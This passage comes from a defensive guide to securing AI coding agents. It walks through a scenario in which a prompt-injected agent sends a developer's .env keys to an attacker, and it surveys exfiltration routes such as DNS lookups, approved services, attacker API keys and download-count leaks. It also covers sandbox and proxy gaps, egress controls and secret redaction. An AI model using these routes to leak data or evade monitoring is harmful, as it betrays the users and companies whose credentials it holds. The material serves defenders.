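Suppose a company has 10,000 agent sessions a day and an attacker has got into one of them. Suppose also that the Purdue rates for selective auditing hold. The auditor then has about a 73% chance of catching the attack. It also flags 5.9% of the 9,999 harmless sessions, which makes about 590 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

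P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.728) / (0.0001 × 0.728 + 0.9999 × 0.059) ≈ 0.0012

That is roughly one real attack per 800 alarms. Auditing every action would raise the chance of catching the attack to about 82% and produce nearly 1,200 false alarms a day. At the false-alarm rate from the validation set, the selective method would produce about 2,400 a day.

Even an auditor that caught every attack would leave the company to find the real ones among 590 false alarms a day if its false-alarm rate stayed at 5.9%. Reducing the false alarms to ten a day would require a rate of 0.1%, and a test with 68 safe runs is far too small to show that an auditor achieves it.

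How disruptive a false alarm is depends on who handles it. If Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, independently of one another, about 18% of sessions with 50 reviewed actions would have at least one mistaken block. Developers can tolerate that because the agent usually tries another way. The same number of alarms would overwhelm a security team, which has to decide which ones to investigate.

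### Tracking where data came from

In information flow control, the harness labels each piece of data by its origin, and ordinary code decides what the agent may do with it. This doesn't require judging how a text is worded or what the agent intends. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and adds a confidentiality label that can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. Trusted text combined with untrusted text is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

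Before each tool call, FIDES can check two rules:

1. An action with consequences, such as sending a message, may run only if the model chose it on the basis of trusted data.
2. Data may go only to recipients who are all allowed to read it.

The request in step 4 of Ines's session would break both rules, because her agent made it after reading a stranger's comment and because the recipient has no right to the contents of .env. Rewording the comment wouldn't help the attacker, as long as the labels are correct.

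The simplest version of this makes an agent almost useless. Once the model has read one untrusted text, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, so it can't take any action with consequences. This spread of labels is known as label creep. FIDES limits it by keeping the model away from the text:

1. When a tool returns untrusted or confidential data that would tighten the conversation's label, FIDES stores it and gives the model only a name for it, such as "email 1".
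2. The model can pass "email 1" to another tool without reading it.
3. If the model needs to know something about the email, it can ask a second model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
4. The policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single word chosen from two.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against assistants that handle tasks like email and bank payments. FIDES stopped every attack when suitable rules were on, but some attacks succeeded when the rules were off, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, its added components reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

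A coding agent is harder to control in this way. An assistant can forward an email without reading it, but Ines's agent has to read the bug report to fix the bug, and a yes-or-no answer wouldn't tell it what the fault is. If the company counts edits as consequential, the agent then couldn't change the code under the first rule. A company could instead block only network requests after the agent has read outside text. That would still have stopped the theft, and the agent could still edit code and run tests.

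Shell commands are also a difficulty for FIDES, which labels a tool's result according to all the data the tool might have read. For a calendar tool, that is the calendar. A shell command could have read almost any file on the laptop, so a cautious system would have to treat most command output as both secret and untrusted. The results on AgentDojo therefore don't show how much work a coding agent could still do under those restrictions.

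Researchers are looking for more precise labels. A method by Siddiqui and colleagues identifies which earlier messages influenced a reply and gives the reply only those messages' labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that this method computes labels but doesn't use them to enforce any rules.

Compacting a long session into a summary also complicates labelling. Shah and Kathrotia explain that later checks fail if the summary loses the labels, but if it takes the strictest label of everything it covers, a single untrusted comment makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

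FIDES can also miss attacks that don't need untrusted tool results or that leak data indirectly. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES would treat the altered description in Microsoft's hypothetical invoice attack as a trusted instruction. They also don't claim to stop leaks through the order or timing of an agent's actions. Meged's attack through Hugging Face's download counts was similar, because the secret was in the pattern of requests. The first rule could have blocked those requests only if the company had classed lookups on well-known websites as actions with consequences.

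## How can data leaving the company be noticed or stopped?

Ines's agent sent the keys to an address the project had never used, which is the easiest kind of theft to spot in network traffic. Stolen data can also leave through services an agent contacts all day. How well a company can notice or stop a theft therefore depends on the route the data takes.

### The ways out

A network monitor normally records where a connection goes, when, and how many bytes pass in each direction. Encryption hides the rest. In such a log, the possible exits look quite different:

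- An unknown address, as in step 4 of Ines's session, appears as a new destination. A company can raise an alert for that, although agents also visit new addresses to read documentation.
- A DNS lookup can carry data in the name itself. An attacker who owns a domain gets the agent to look up a name that begins with the password, and the lookup travels to the attacker's DNS server even if no connection follows. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* demonstrates this with a flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-55284. Text in a file made the agent put data from .env into the address of a ping command. A log of lookups would include the odd name, but a log of web connections would not.
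- An approved service such as GitHub accepts comments, files and gists (short texts that people can share by link). The log shows one more connection to GitHub.
- A package upload goes to a registry that the agent already uses to install packages. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* points out that a credential can leave inside an npm package. Only the number of bytes sent might look unusual.
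- The model provider receives almost everything the agent reads, so traffic to it is constant. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes an attack by the security company PromptArmor on another Anthropic agent. The injected instructions included the attacker's own Anthropic API key, and the agent uploaded files to the attacker's account. Anthropic's address was on the approved list.
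- Code that sends data later produces no suspicious traffic during the session. The agent adds a request to the project, and the data leaves when a build server or a production server runs the code.

Separating the agent's traffic from the developer's helps with monitoring. McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* reports that Claude Code's web tool fetches pages directly from the developer's machine and labels its requests "Claude-User". A company can read that label only if it decrypts the traffic, and programs the agent starts from a shell don't add it to their requests.

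### Forcing traffic through a proxy

An egress allowlist names the destinations that an agent may contact. A proxy can enforce that list, but only if programs can't go around the proxy. The sandbox takes away the other routes. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and everything they start, and a network request goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox. On Linux, the command gets a separate network space with no connection to the company's network. On macOS, the system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
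2. Claude Code tells the command's programs where to find the proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. Programs that ignore this, such as most database clients, can't connect at all.
3. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
4. If the hostname is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its address. It normally refuses names that lead only to the machine itself or to certain local services, such as the one that gives cloud machines their credentials. Otherwise it makes the connection.
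5. If the hostname is on neither list, the outcome depends on the settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer. With a strict allowlist, the proxy refuses.

This should also prevent sandboxed commands from leaking data through DNS lookups. They can't bypass the proxy, which looks up only names that the allowlist permits. With a strict allowlist, the proxy would have stopped step 4 even though the model had followed the stranger's instruction.

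In auto mode, the agent lists the extra hosts a command needs, and the reviewing model evaluates them together with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that command only. Anthropic says a strict allowlist or an administrator's lock overrides this, which is safer because even a command that would convince the reviewing model can't add a host.

Codex has separate switches for network access and for its proxy. If a company turns on network access but not the proxy, commands can connect directly to any address. If both are on but no rules are set, commands can't reach any outside address. A rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it, and administrators can make their own allowlist the only one that applies.

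Codex also blocks an allowed hostname if it resolves to a private IP address. OpenAI warns that this check can't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's DNS server gives a harmless address for the check and a different one for the connection. It recommends that companies worried about hostile DNS add another control at a lower network layer.

Companies can replace Claude Code's built-in proxy with their own. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists decrypting web traffic and logging every request among the reasons to do so. But Claude Code then stops applying its own domain lists to that traffic, so a proxy that only logs would let everything through. A company can keep the allowlist check by placing its proxy after the built-in one instead of replacing it.

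According to Formal, Claude Code has separate proxy settings for its own traffic and for shell commands. If a company sets a proxy only for the commands, the proxy's log won't include the pages the web tool fetches.

### What the sandbox doesn't cover

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting prevents this. Administrators can require the sandbox, which makes Claude Code exit on machines that don't support it.

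An agent may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In auto mode, the reviewing model approves or rejects the request. If the developer has a rule that approves every command using `curl`, a common tool for web requests, that rule approves the rerun without a prompt. A company that relies on the sandbox to stop data theft should turn off the option to rerun commands outside it.

The built-in web tool, MCP servers and hooks all run outside the sandbox, and the list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web tool. If Ines's agent had used that tool in step 4, the proxy in the sandbox would not have received the request.

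An attack called TrustFall uses this gap before the model does anything. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a repository can define an MCP server that starts as soon as the developer agrees to trust the folder. The server can then read keys and connect to the attacker. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine to put these programs behind one boundary. A container also needs its own egress allowlist, because without one the MCP server could still connect to the attacker.

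The sandbox offers some protection against delayed theft by blocking commands from changing files that would later run on the laptop with more access, such as shell startup files, code-management hooks and Claude Code's settings. If an administrator turns off these file restrictions but keeps the network ones, data can bypass the proxy. A command could edit a startup file, and the next terminal Ines opened would run outside the sandbox and send the data.

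But the agent has to be able to change the project's source code. If it adds a network request to that code, a reviewer has to notice it, or the server that runs the code needs its own allowlist.

### When the thief uses an approved service

An allowlist's main weakness is that traffic to an approved service looks normal. Guan got four credentials out through GitHub, and Meged got data out through Hugging Face's download counts. PromptArmor warns that data can leave through commonly approved domains. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic revised its containment designs after failures that included leaks through permitted routes.

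Anthropic's documentation warns against allowing broad domains such as github.com. One risk is that anyone can post comments and files there. The documentation also mentions domain fronting, in which a program gives the proxy an approved hostname and then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This may work on hosting networks that serve many sites, because the proxy reads the hostname the program supplies but doesn't look inside the encrypted connection.

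Companies can limit which accounts and repositories an agent can reach, as well as which hosts. The proxy in Docker's sandbox can filter web requests by method, path and query, so a company can allow only part of a service. For example, it could permit downloads from its own repositories and refuse requests that create gists. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy must decrypt it. OpenAI's example policy for Codex's reviewer lists `github.com/my-org` as trusted, rather than all of GitHub, but this only guides a language model's judgement. The domain list for Codex's proxy still contains only hostnames.

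Limiting which repository the agent can access isn't enough for Ines's company, because its bug tracker is public. An agent allowed to comment on the company's own bugs can publish a key where the attacker will find it, as happened in Guan's tests. A read-only token would prevent that. Ines's agent could still read the bug and change the code on her laptop, and Ines could submit the result herself.

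A read-only token doesn't stop an attacker who supplies their own token, as PromptArmor did with Anthropic's API. To stop that, the proxy has to check whose account each request uses and block requests that use any account but the company's. The two limits work better together, because the token only restricts what the agent can do with the company's account.

Agents that work unattended have to submit their own changes, so a read-only token isn't enough. For its cloud sessions, Anthropic puts a credential with narrow permissions inside the sandbox, and a proxy outside swaps it for the real GitHub token. Anthropic also restricts which branches the agent can push to. An attacker could still send stolen text out in a permitted change, but would not get the real token from the sandbox.

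### Keeping the real key away from the agent

Anthropic argues that credentials can't leak from a sandbox if they never enter it. This holds for every route out, including approved services. Codex's cloud version applies the same idea. It makes secrets available while a setup script installs the project's packages, then removes them before the agent starts.

On a laptop, Claude Code can give shell commands a placeholder instead of a key. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to hosts the company has listed for that key. If an injected command sends the placeholder to any other host, that host receives a useless string. The agent's legitimate requests to listed hosts still work.

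The protection applies only to sandboxed shell commands. Ines's agent opened .env with the file-reading tool, which would return the real password, so a separate permission rule has to block that tool from reading the file. Codex administrators can similarly deny access to every .env file, but on native Windows this rule doesn't stop shell commands from reading them.

The other problem is that a secret could still leak through an approved service. The proxy replaces placeholders with real secrets inside the contents of a request, so if an agent posted a GitHub token's placeholder as a comment, the proxy might insert the real token before GitHub published it. Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear whether this would happen, so a company should test it with a fake token before relying on placeholders. Masking also requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic.

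### Data loss prevention, volume and canary tokens

Data loss prevention software searches outgoing data for sensitive content, such as card numbers or keys, and can block what it finds. It can search encrypted traffic only if something decrypts the traffic first. It also has to recognise the content, which GitHub's scanner failed to do in Guan's attack on Copilot. It would find nothing in Meged's attack through download counts.

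A volume baseline records how much data a machine or account normally sends, and the company raises an alert when it sends far more. This can reveal somebody copying a whole repository. It would not have caught Ines's agent, because the two keys it sent fit in a few hundred bytes.

Claude Code's events include the size of each tool call's input, which measures the text of the command rather than the data it sends. A forty-character command can upload a gigabyte, so a baseline for outgoing data needs byte counts from the network.

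| Exit | Allowlist of hosts | Data loss prevention | Volume baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown address | Blocks it | Works on decrypted traffic | Large thefts only |
| DNS lookup | Blocks it if commands can't make their own lookups | Only if the software reads lookups | Many lookups under one domain |
| Approved service | Lets it through | Works on decrypted traffic | Large thefts only |
| Package upload | Lets it through if the registry is approved | Has to unpack the package | Useful on machines that normally only download |
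| Model provider | Lets it through | Difficult, because ordinary prompts contain the same files | Weak, because agents send so much anyway |
| Code that sends data later | Only on the server that runs the code | Only on that server | Only on that server |

A canary token is a fake credential that does nothing except raise an alert when somebody tries to use it. Ines's company could put a fake cloud key in .env next to the real ones. If the file leaked and somebody tried the fake key, the service that checks it would send an alert, no matter how the file had got out. Using a different fake key on each laptop would also show whose file had leaked.

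Canary tokens raise few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, although an agent trying to fix a login error might test every key it finds. The alert comes only when a thief tries the fake key, which may never happen if the thief tries the real payment key first or wants only the source code. A company can get an earlier warning by having its proxy look for the fake key in outgoing requests, but this check can miss the same leaks as other scanning.

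Attackers who use AI agents will probably find the fake keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and directed an attack agent at it. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including one that a developer had deleted in the next change. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. The model then declined to use the credentials, so a canary token would not have triggered an alert in that test, but attackers won't always be using a model that declines.

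If an agent commits a secret to GitHub and someone removes it a minute later, the secret remains in the project's history and can still be stolen, so the company has to replace it.

### How much time a company has

In the event shown earlier, Ines's agent sent the keys in 640 milliseconds. Claude Code creates the `tool_result` event only after a command has finished, so the event arrives after the keys have been sent. The `tool_decision` event comes before the command runs, but Claude Code may take up to five seconds to send it and doesn't wait for a reply from the SIEM. Only a control that holds up the request, such as the proxy or the reviewing model, can stop a theft this quick.

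How quickly an alert leads to new keys varies between companies, but a rough example shows which delays matter. Suppose the SIEM checks new events every minute, an analyst opens the alert after 15 minutes, and replacing the keys takes another five:

| Time after the theft | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Claude Code has sent its event |
| About 1 minute | The SIEM has raised an alert |
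| About 16 minutes | An analyst has opened it |
| About 21 minutes | The keys no longer work |

Exporting events faster would barely reduce the total, because almost all of it is human time. If the SIEM cancelled keys automatically, the whole process could take little more than a minute, but each false alarm would then break something.

Attackers can be faster than the 21 minutes in the example. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker used an AI agent built on ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing. The agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked credential and used it to sign in to Microsoft's login service. Five minutes after starting the search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies keep other secrets. When one batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of the interface, it corrected them without human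 help, and they worked about 28 seconds after the failure.

Those five minutes count from the start of the search, and the credential could have leaked much earlier, so the figure doesn't show how soon after a leak somebody will find a key. It does suggest that once an attacker has a key, an analyst who takes a quarter of an hour to open an alert may be too late. By then the company also has to replace everything in the vault. Some intrusions are slower. Help Net Security cites an FBI alert in which attackers using ARTEX went from picking a target to privileged access in under three hours, which is long enough for a person to respond.

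Slow exfiltration can also give defenders time to respond. Meged's method needed many requests to Hugging Face to leak one secret, so an alert on the first few dozen might let defenders stop the theft before the attacker had the whole key.

How useful a late alert is also depends on what was stolen. A company can still cancel a stolen key and limit the damage, but once source code or customer records have been copied, it can only use the alert to find out what it lost.

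## How do secrets get into logs, and how are they kept out?

Even if nobody attacks Ines, her agent opens .env to run the tests, and the payment key in that file starts to get copied. The harness, the operating system and the build server all copy text without checking whether it contains a secret.

### One key, many copies

On an ordinary afternoon, the payment key could spread like this:

1. The agent opens .env with its file-reading tool. The harness adds the contents to the prompt and sends them to the model provider, then sends them again with every later request. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company stores commercial customers' data for 30 days, or not at all under an arrangement called zero data retention.
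2. The harness also writes the contents to the transcript on the laptop. Anthropic warns that anything passing through a tool ends up there as plain text, including file contents, command output and pasted text.
3. The agent tries out the payment service with a web request and puts the key in the command. Endpoint software may log the full command line, and so does Claude Code if the tool details setting is on.
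4. The request fails, and the program prints everything it sent, including the key. This error output goes into the prompt and the transcript too.
5. The agent writes the key into a test file to make the test pass, and Ines commits the file.
6. A build server runs the test, which fails again and prints the key in the build log.

A more careful agent would write a variable name, such as `$PAYMENT_KEY`, in its command. But the shell replaces the name with the value before it starts the program, so the endpoint log could still contain the key even though the harness's event would contain only the name.

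| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model provider | Until the session ends or compaction drops it |
| Provider's stored requests | The model provider | 30 days at Anthropic, or no storage under zero data retention |
| Local transcript | Any program running under Ines's account | 30 days by default |
| Command line | Some other programs while it runs, then anyone with access to the endpoint log | As long as the company keeps that log |
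| Error output | Anyone who can read the transcript or the build log | As long as those last |
| Monitoring system, with content logging on | Everyone who can search it | As long as the company chooses |
| Build log | Everyone who can open the project's builds, which can mean the public | As long as the build service keeps it |
| Commit | Everyone with a copy of the repository | Indefinitely |

Ines can create longer-lived copies without meaning to. If she reports a problem with the `/feedback` command, Claude Code sends her whole conversation to Anthropic, which keeps it for five years. If she agrees to share a transcript after a satisfaction survey, Claude Code removes keys in known formats but uploads file contents otherwise unchanged, and Anthropic keeps them for up to six months. Claude Code might recognise and remove the payment key, but probably not the database password.

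### An old weakness and a leak through build logs

Secrets in logs were a problem long before coding agents. MITRE's *CWE-532*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers any product that writes sensitive information to a log file. According to the entry, logs often give attackers a less protected path to that information. One of its examples is an SSH key password written to a build log.

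MITRE advises against writing secrets into logs. In an ordinary program, a programmer can delete the line that logs a password, but a harness that records whole conversations has no such line, because the same code stores both harmless test results and the contents of .env.

In March 2025, attackers exposed projects' secrets in build logs by taking over tj-actions/changed-files, a component for GitHub's automated jobs that lists the files in a code change. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30066* explains that they moved existing version labels to a malicious copy. Projects that used those labels then ran the attackers' code without changing anything themselves.

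According to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*, that code extracted secrets from the process running the job. The secrets appeared in the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk.

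According to Fluid Attacks, the attack affected over 23,000 repositories, but fewer may have leaked anything publicly, because the malicious version was available for only about a day and outsiders normally can't open a private project's logs. StepSecurity, a company that monitors build jobs, noticed the attack because jobs contacted an unexpected address. No coding agent was involved, but as in Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, the thief could collect the secrets by opening a web page.

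### How often do agents leak secrets?

Much of the data on leaked secrets comes from GitGuardian, which sells scanning tools and so benefits from alarming numbers. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before.

GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the commits that named Claude Code as co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, but fell to 13 by December, roughly the same as for humans. The decline is more credible because reporting it doesn't help GitGuardian sell scanners. The yearly 3.2% can't be an average of the monthly rates, since it is slightly higher than the August peak, so GitGuardian presumably counted the two in different ways.

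Part of the gap came from commit size. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, so in August the difference per line was probably only about 20%. Early users may also have been building new applications that needed many new keys, which would raise the rate regardless of who wrote the code. GitGuardian stresses that developers decide what to commit.

The comparison covers only public repositories and only commits that still carry Claude Code's attribution line. Private code may well contain more secrets, since GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored and in 5.6% of the public ones.

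The best evidence on copies of secrets on developers' machines comes from GitGuardian's analysis of data stolen by a second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm. The data came from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build machines. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and tool caches. GitGuardian expects the true number to be higher because the worm didn't search the folders where agents store their memory.

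It also found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that users of OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, had made public in early 2026. One secret gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation. Both sets of figures suggest that a search of coding agents' transcripts would find many secrets, though neither measures how many those transcripts contain.

### Should a company record the full text?

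Content logging helps investigators but also gives thieves a new target. Without it, the log of Ines's session doesn't show what she asked for or which files the agent opened. If the payment service reports a stolen key six weeks later, the company may have to replace every key on her laptop because it can't tell which ones leaked. The company can't recreate the missing record at that point, though it could have replaced a key that got into a log.

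One argument against content logging is that it would give the payment service's key to everyone who can read the log, and most of them have no right to use that service. It would also collect secrets from hundreds of laptops in one system, so a thief would only have to break into that system to get them. The monitoring system may keep its copy long after the laptop has deleted the transcript. Anthropic advises companies to turn on tool details only if their collector has approval to hold content as sensitive as the session itself.

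Much depends on whether the company would replace a key that turned up in a log. GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked on public GitHub and worked in 2022, and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Companies probably pay even less attention to keys in their own logs.

A reasonable compromise is to record commands and file paths for everyone, but store tool output separately, let fewer people read it, and delete it sooner. Commands and paths would have been enough to reveal the theft from Ines's laptop. Recording full text is easier to justify for unattended agents that process public bug reports, because they are exposed to the most hostile text, no developer is there to describe what happened, and the company can give them very few secrets.

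Companies can also leave the full text on laptops and collect it only after an alert. This avoids a central store of secrets, but it fails if nobody notices the theft within 30 days or if the agent deletes its own transcript.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

A key that never enters the agent's prompt or commands can't spread to most of the places in the table. The simplest way to keep a real key out is to put a test key, which can't move real money, in .env. Ines's agent was only fixing a spreadsheet export, so it didn't need the real key.

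If the agent needs real access, the company can issue short-lived tokens. A token that expires after an hour is useless for almost all of the 30 days the transcript is kept. Codex supports this for its own connection to a model by running a company-supplied command to fetch a token. In OpenAI's example, it fetches a new one every five minutes. Short lifetimes help much less against a live attack, because a thief who receives a token within a second can use it until it expires.

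A credential broker goes further by holding the real key and adding it to requests after they leave the agent, so the prompt, the transcript and the exported events contain at most a placeholder. Examples are the placeholder proxy in Claude Code's sandbox and the proxy for GitHub tokens in Anthropic's cloud sessions. NVIDIA also recommends injecting secrets without exposing them to the agent.

A broker has limits, though. Some services repeat the key in an error message or reply with a new token, so the broker has to check replies as well. A program that uses a key to sign data needs the key itself, unless the broker can do the signing. The broker also doesn't prevent misuse of the service. If the key allows refunds, an agent following a stranger's instructions could still request one. And if the broker logs complete requests after adding the key, its own log will contain the key.

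Secrets can also reach the agent through environment variables. OpenAI's Codex can withhold variables from the commands it runs if their names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. A variable called DATABASE_URL would get through this filter, although database addresses often include a password. A company can also set Codex to pass only the variables the commands need, which is safer.

Secrets also come from configuration files for MCP servers. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked at the time. It partly blames official setup guides, which often show users how to put a key directly in the file. Even if the file is never published, an agent that opens it to fix a connection problem copies the key into its prompt.

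NVIDIA also recommends managing how long a sandbox exists, because code and secrets accumulate in one that runs for months.

### Redaction by pattern and by entropy

Some secrets will still get through, for instance when Ines pastes a key into her request and asks why the payment service rejects it. The company's collector is a convenient place to redact them before the text reaches the monitoring system, because every exported record passes through it. Redaction there doesn't change the copies in the transcript or at the model provider.

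Many services issue keys in a fixed format, so a scanner can search for that format. Suppose the payment service's keys consist of `pay_live_` and 16 letters or digits, such as:

`pay_live_k7Qz2LxV9bRm4TwD`

A rule that looks for exactly this format would rarely raise a false alarm. But someone has to write a rule for each service, and new services keep appearing. In 2025, GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and it cites them as an example of protection lagging behind new providers.

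Passwords and many internal tokens have no fixed format. For these, a scanner can measure how varied the characters are, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the share of the string that one character makes up, and the sum includes each different character once. The result is in bits per character. In the variable name `spreadsheet_rows`, which has 16 characters, "s" and "e" each appear three times, "r" appears twice, and eight other characters appear once:

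H = 2 × (3/16) × log2(16/3) + (2/16) × log2(8) + 8 × (1/16) × log2(16) ≈ 3.28

In the random part of the payment key, all 16 characters are different, so each has a share of 1/16 and H = log2(16) = 4. A scanner that flags anything above 3.5 bits would catch the key and ignore the variable name. It would do worse on other strings:

| String | What it is | Bits per character | Result with a limit of 3.5 |
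|---|---|---|---|
| `k7Qz2LxV9bRm4TwD` | Random part of a key | 4.00 | Caught |
| `spreadsheet_rows` | Variable name | 3.28 | Correctly ignored |
| `sunshine2024` | Password | 3.08 | Missed |
| `abcdefghijklmnop` | Start of the alphabet | 4.00 | False alarm |

The password scores lower than the variable name, so any limit low enough to catch the password would also flag the variable name. The alphabet scores as high as the key because the formula ignores the order of the characters. Commit identifiers, which are common in developers' logs, also look random and typically score about 3.7.

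Scanners therefore also check context, such as a nearby variable called "password". GitGuardian combines entropy and context with a machine-learning filter that removes false alarms. It reports that in internal tests, more than 99% of the remaining findings were real secrets. That figure doesn't measure how many secrets the scanner misses, and GitGuardian accepts that the filter discards some doubtful cases.

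A scanner can also miss a secret written in another form. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, turns `pay_live_` into `cGF5X2xpdmVf`, which the rule for payment keys wouldn't match. An entropy check might still flag the result, but not if the agent splits the key into short pieces. Guan got tokens past GitHub's scanner by re-encoding them.

This also happens by accident. Many programs log in to web services by sending the user name and password in base64, and an error message may print them that way. A scanner can decode base64 before searching, but it can't try every possible encoding.

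A company can also search for the exact values of its own secrets, which works for passwords without a recognisable format. The redaction program must have access to those values, and this method misses re-encoded copies too.

Some redaction tools replace a secret with its hash, so an analyst can tell that the same secret appears in two places without reading it. This is unsafe for short passwords, because an attacker can hash likely guesses and compare the results. Anthropic gives the same reason for not exporting its digest of a company's settings by default. A keyed hash avoids this problem as long as the key stays out of the logs, because nobody can compute the hash without the key.

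### Redaction by name

A company could delete whole fields that are likely to contain secrets instead of searching the text for them. This can easily fail, and Claude Code is an example. When prompt logging is on, the developer's request appears in the `prompt` attribute of a `user_prompt` event. Suppose the company configures its collector to delete that attribute and confirms that the deletion works.

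Since version 2.1.287, Claude Code has put the same text in a second attribute, `prompt_text`. Anthropic added it because some monitoring systems treat the dot in `prompt.id` as a sign of nesting and can then lose the text in `prompt`. After the update, the company's old rule would still delete `prompt`, but the key that Ines pasted would reach the monitoring system in `prompt_text`.

Anthropic tells companies to name both attributes in the rule, but that isn't enough if traces are on. The span for each prompt also contains the prompt text, in `user_prompt`. An optional mode, detailed beta tracing, adds the text to other attributes such as `new_context`.

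A safer rule lists the attributes to keep and deletes all others, so the collector drops new attributes, even useful ones, until somebody has checked them. When Claude Code exports a company's managed settings, it similarly leaves out any setting it doesn't recognise and hides text values unless they come from a fixed list of options.

Such a rule doesn't remove secrets from the attributes it keeps. If the company keeps commands, it also needs pattern matching to remove any keys in them. It can test both measures by pasting a fake key into a prompt, having the agent use it in a command, and then searching the monitoring system for it. The `prompt_text` example is a good reason to repeat the test after every update.

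### Limiting who can read the full text, and for how long

Redaction will miss some secrets, so the company should also limit access to the redacted logs. Claude Code can send events and traces to different collectors. Because it puts tool output in the traces, a company can give most analysts access to the events and only a few investigators access to the traces. Commands in the events can still contain keys, so the events need redaction too.

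Anthropic advises against storing the collector's password in the variables of its cloud environments, because anyone who uses an environment can read them.

Any program running under Ines's account on the laptop, including her next agent session, can read her transcripts. An attacker could inject an instruction to search old transcripts for keys, including keys Ines has since removed from .env. NVIDIA recommends preventing agents from reading files outside the project, which would stop this search.

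Deleting old transcripts limits how many secrets they can expose. Administrators can set how many days Claude Code keeps transcripts, with a minimum of one. Some developers want to keep them longer. Willison (2025), who had 379 MB of session logs, called the 30-day deletion a "nasty default" and published a setting that delays it for 274 years. A company can prevent developers from extending the period by fixing it in managed settings.

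Claude Code deletes old transcripts only when somebody uses it. If Ines moves to another team and never opens it again, her transcripts stay on the laptop. Claude Code also pauses deletion if it can't read its settings reliably, though setting the retention period centrally prevents most of these pauses. A company can check for problems by collecting the `retention_sweep` event, which records when deletion last ran and how many files it failed to remove. A missing event doesn't prove anything is wrong, because a short session may end before deletion starts.

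A company may not want any transcript of automated jobs on shared machines. tsukuboshi's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* describes the `--no-session-persistence` option, which stops Claude Code from saving one in non-interactive runs. The company should first export what it needs for an investigation, because nobody can recover the rest afterwards.

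Copies held by the provider follow separate rules. Anthropic lets enterprise customers set how long it keeps their chats, with a minimum of 30 days, but this setting doesn't cover features that run Claude Code in the cloud. Laws may also require a company to keep certain records for longer.

### Revoking what leaked

Deleting a leaked key from a log doesn't make the key safe, because somebody may already have copied it. GitGuardian found that several credentials exposed on company servers left open to the internet by mistake still worked after the owners closed the servers. Only revoking the key, so that the service no longer accepts it, makes every copy useless.

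Companies often put off replacing an exposed key because the same key may be in build systems, container images and several repositories, and revoking it breaks anything that still uses it. The usual solution is to create a second key, move each program to it, check that nothing still uses the first key, and then revoke the first key. If a thief may already have the key, that takes too long, and the company should revoke it at once and accept the disruption.

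Some security teams with hundreds of findings start with the secrets that a scanner can confirm by trying them. GitGuardian says this misses 46% of critical secrets, because no automatic test exists for many internal passwords. It also estimates that about 10% of working secrets give access to nothing important. Both figures depend on GitGuardian's own risk score, which is part of what it sells, but the underlying point is sound because a scanner can't test a password for a database it can't reach.

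The table of readers is a better guide for the copies of Ines's payment key. The company should revoke the key immediately if it appeared in a public build log or commit. A key in the monitoring system also needs replacing, because many people could have read it and the company may be unable to show that nobody did. A copy in the local transcript is less urgent while .env is on the same laptop, since a program that can read one can usually read the other.

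## How does a security team turn the records into alerts and act on them?

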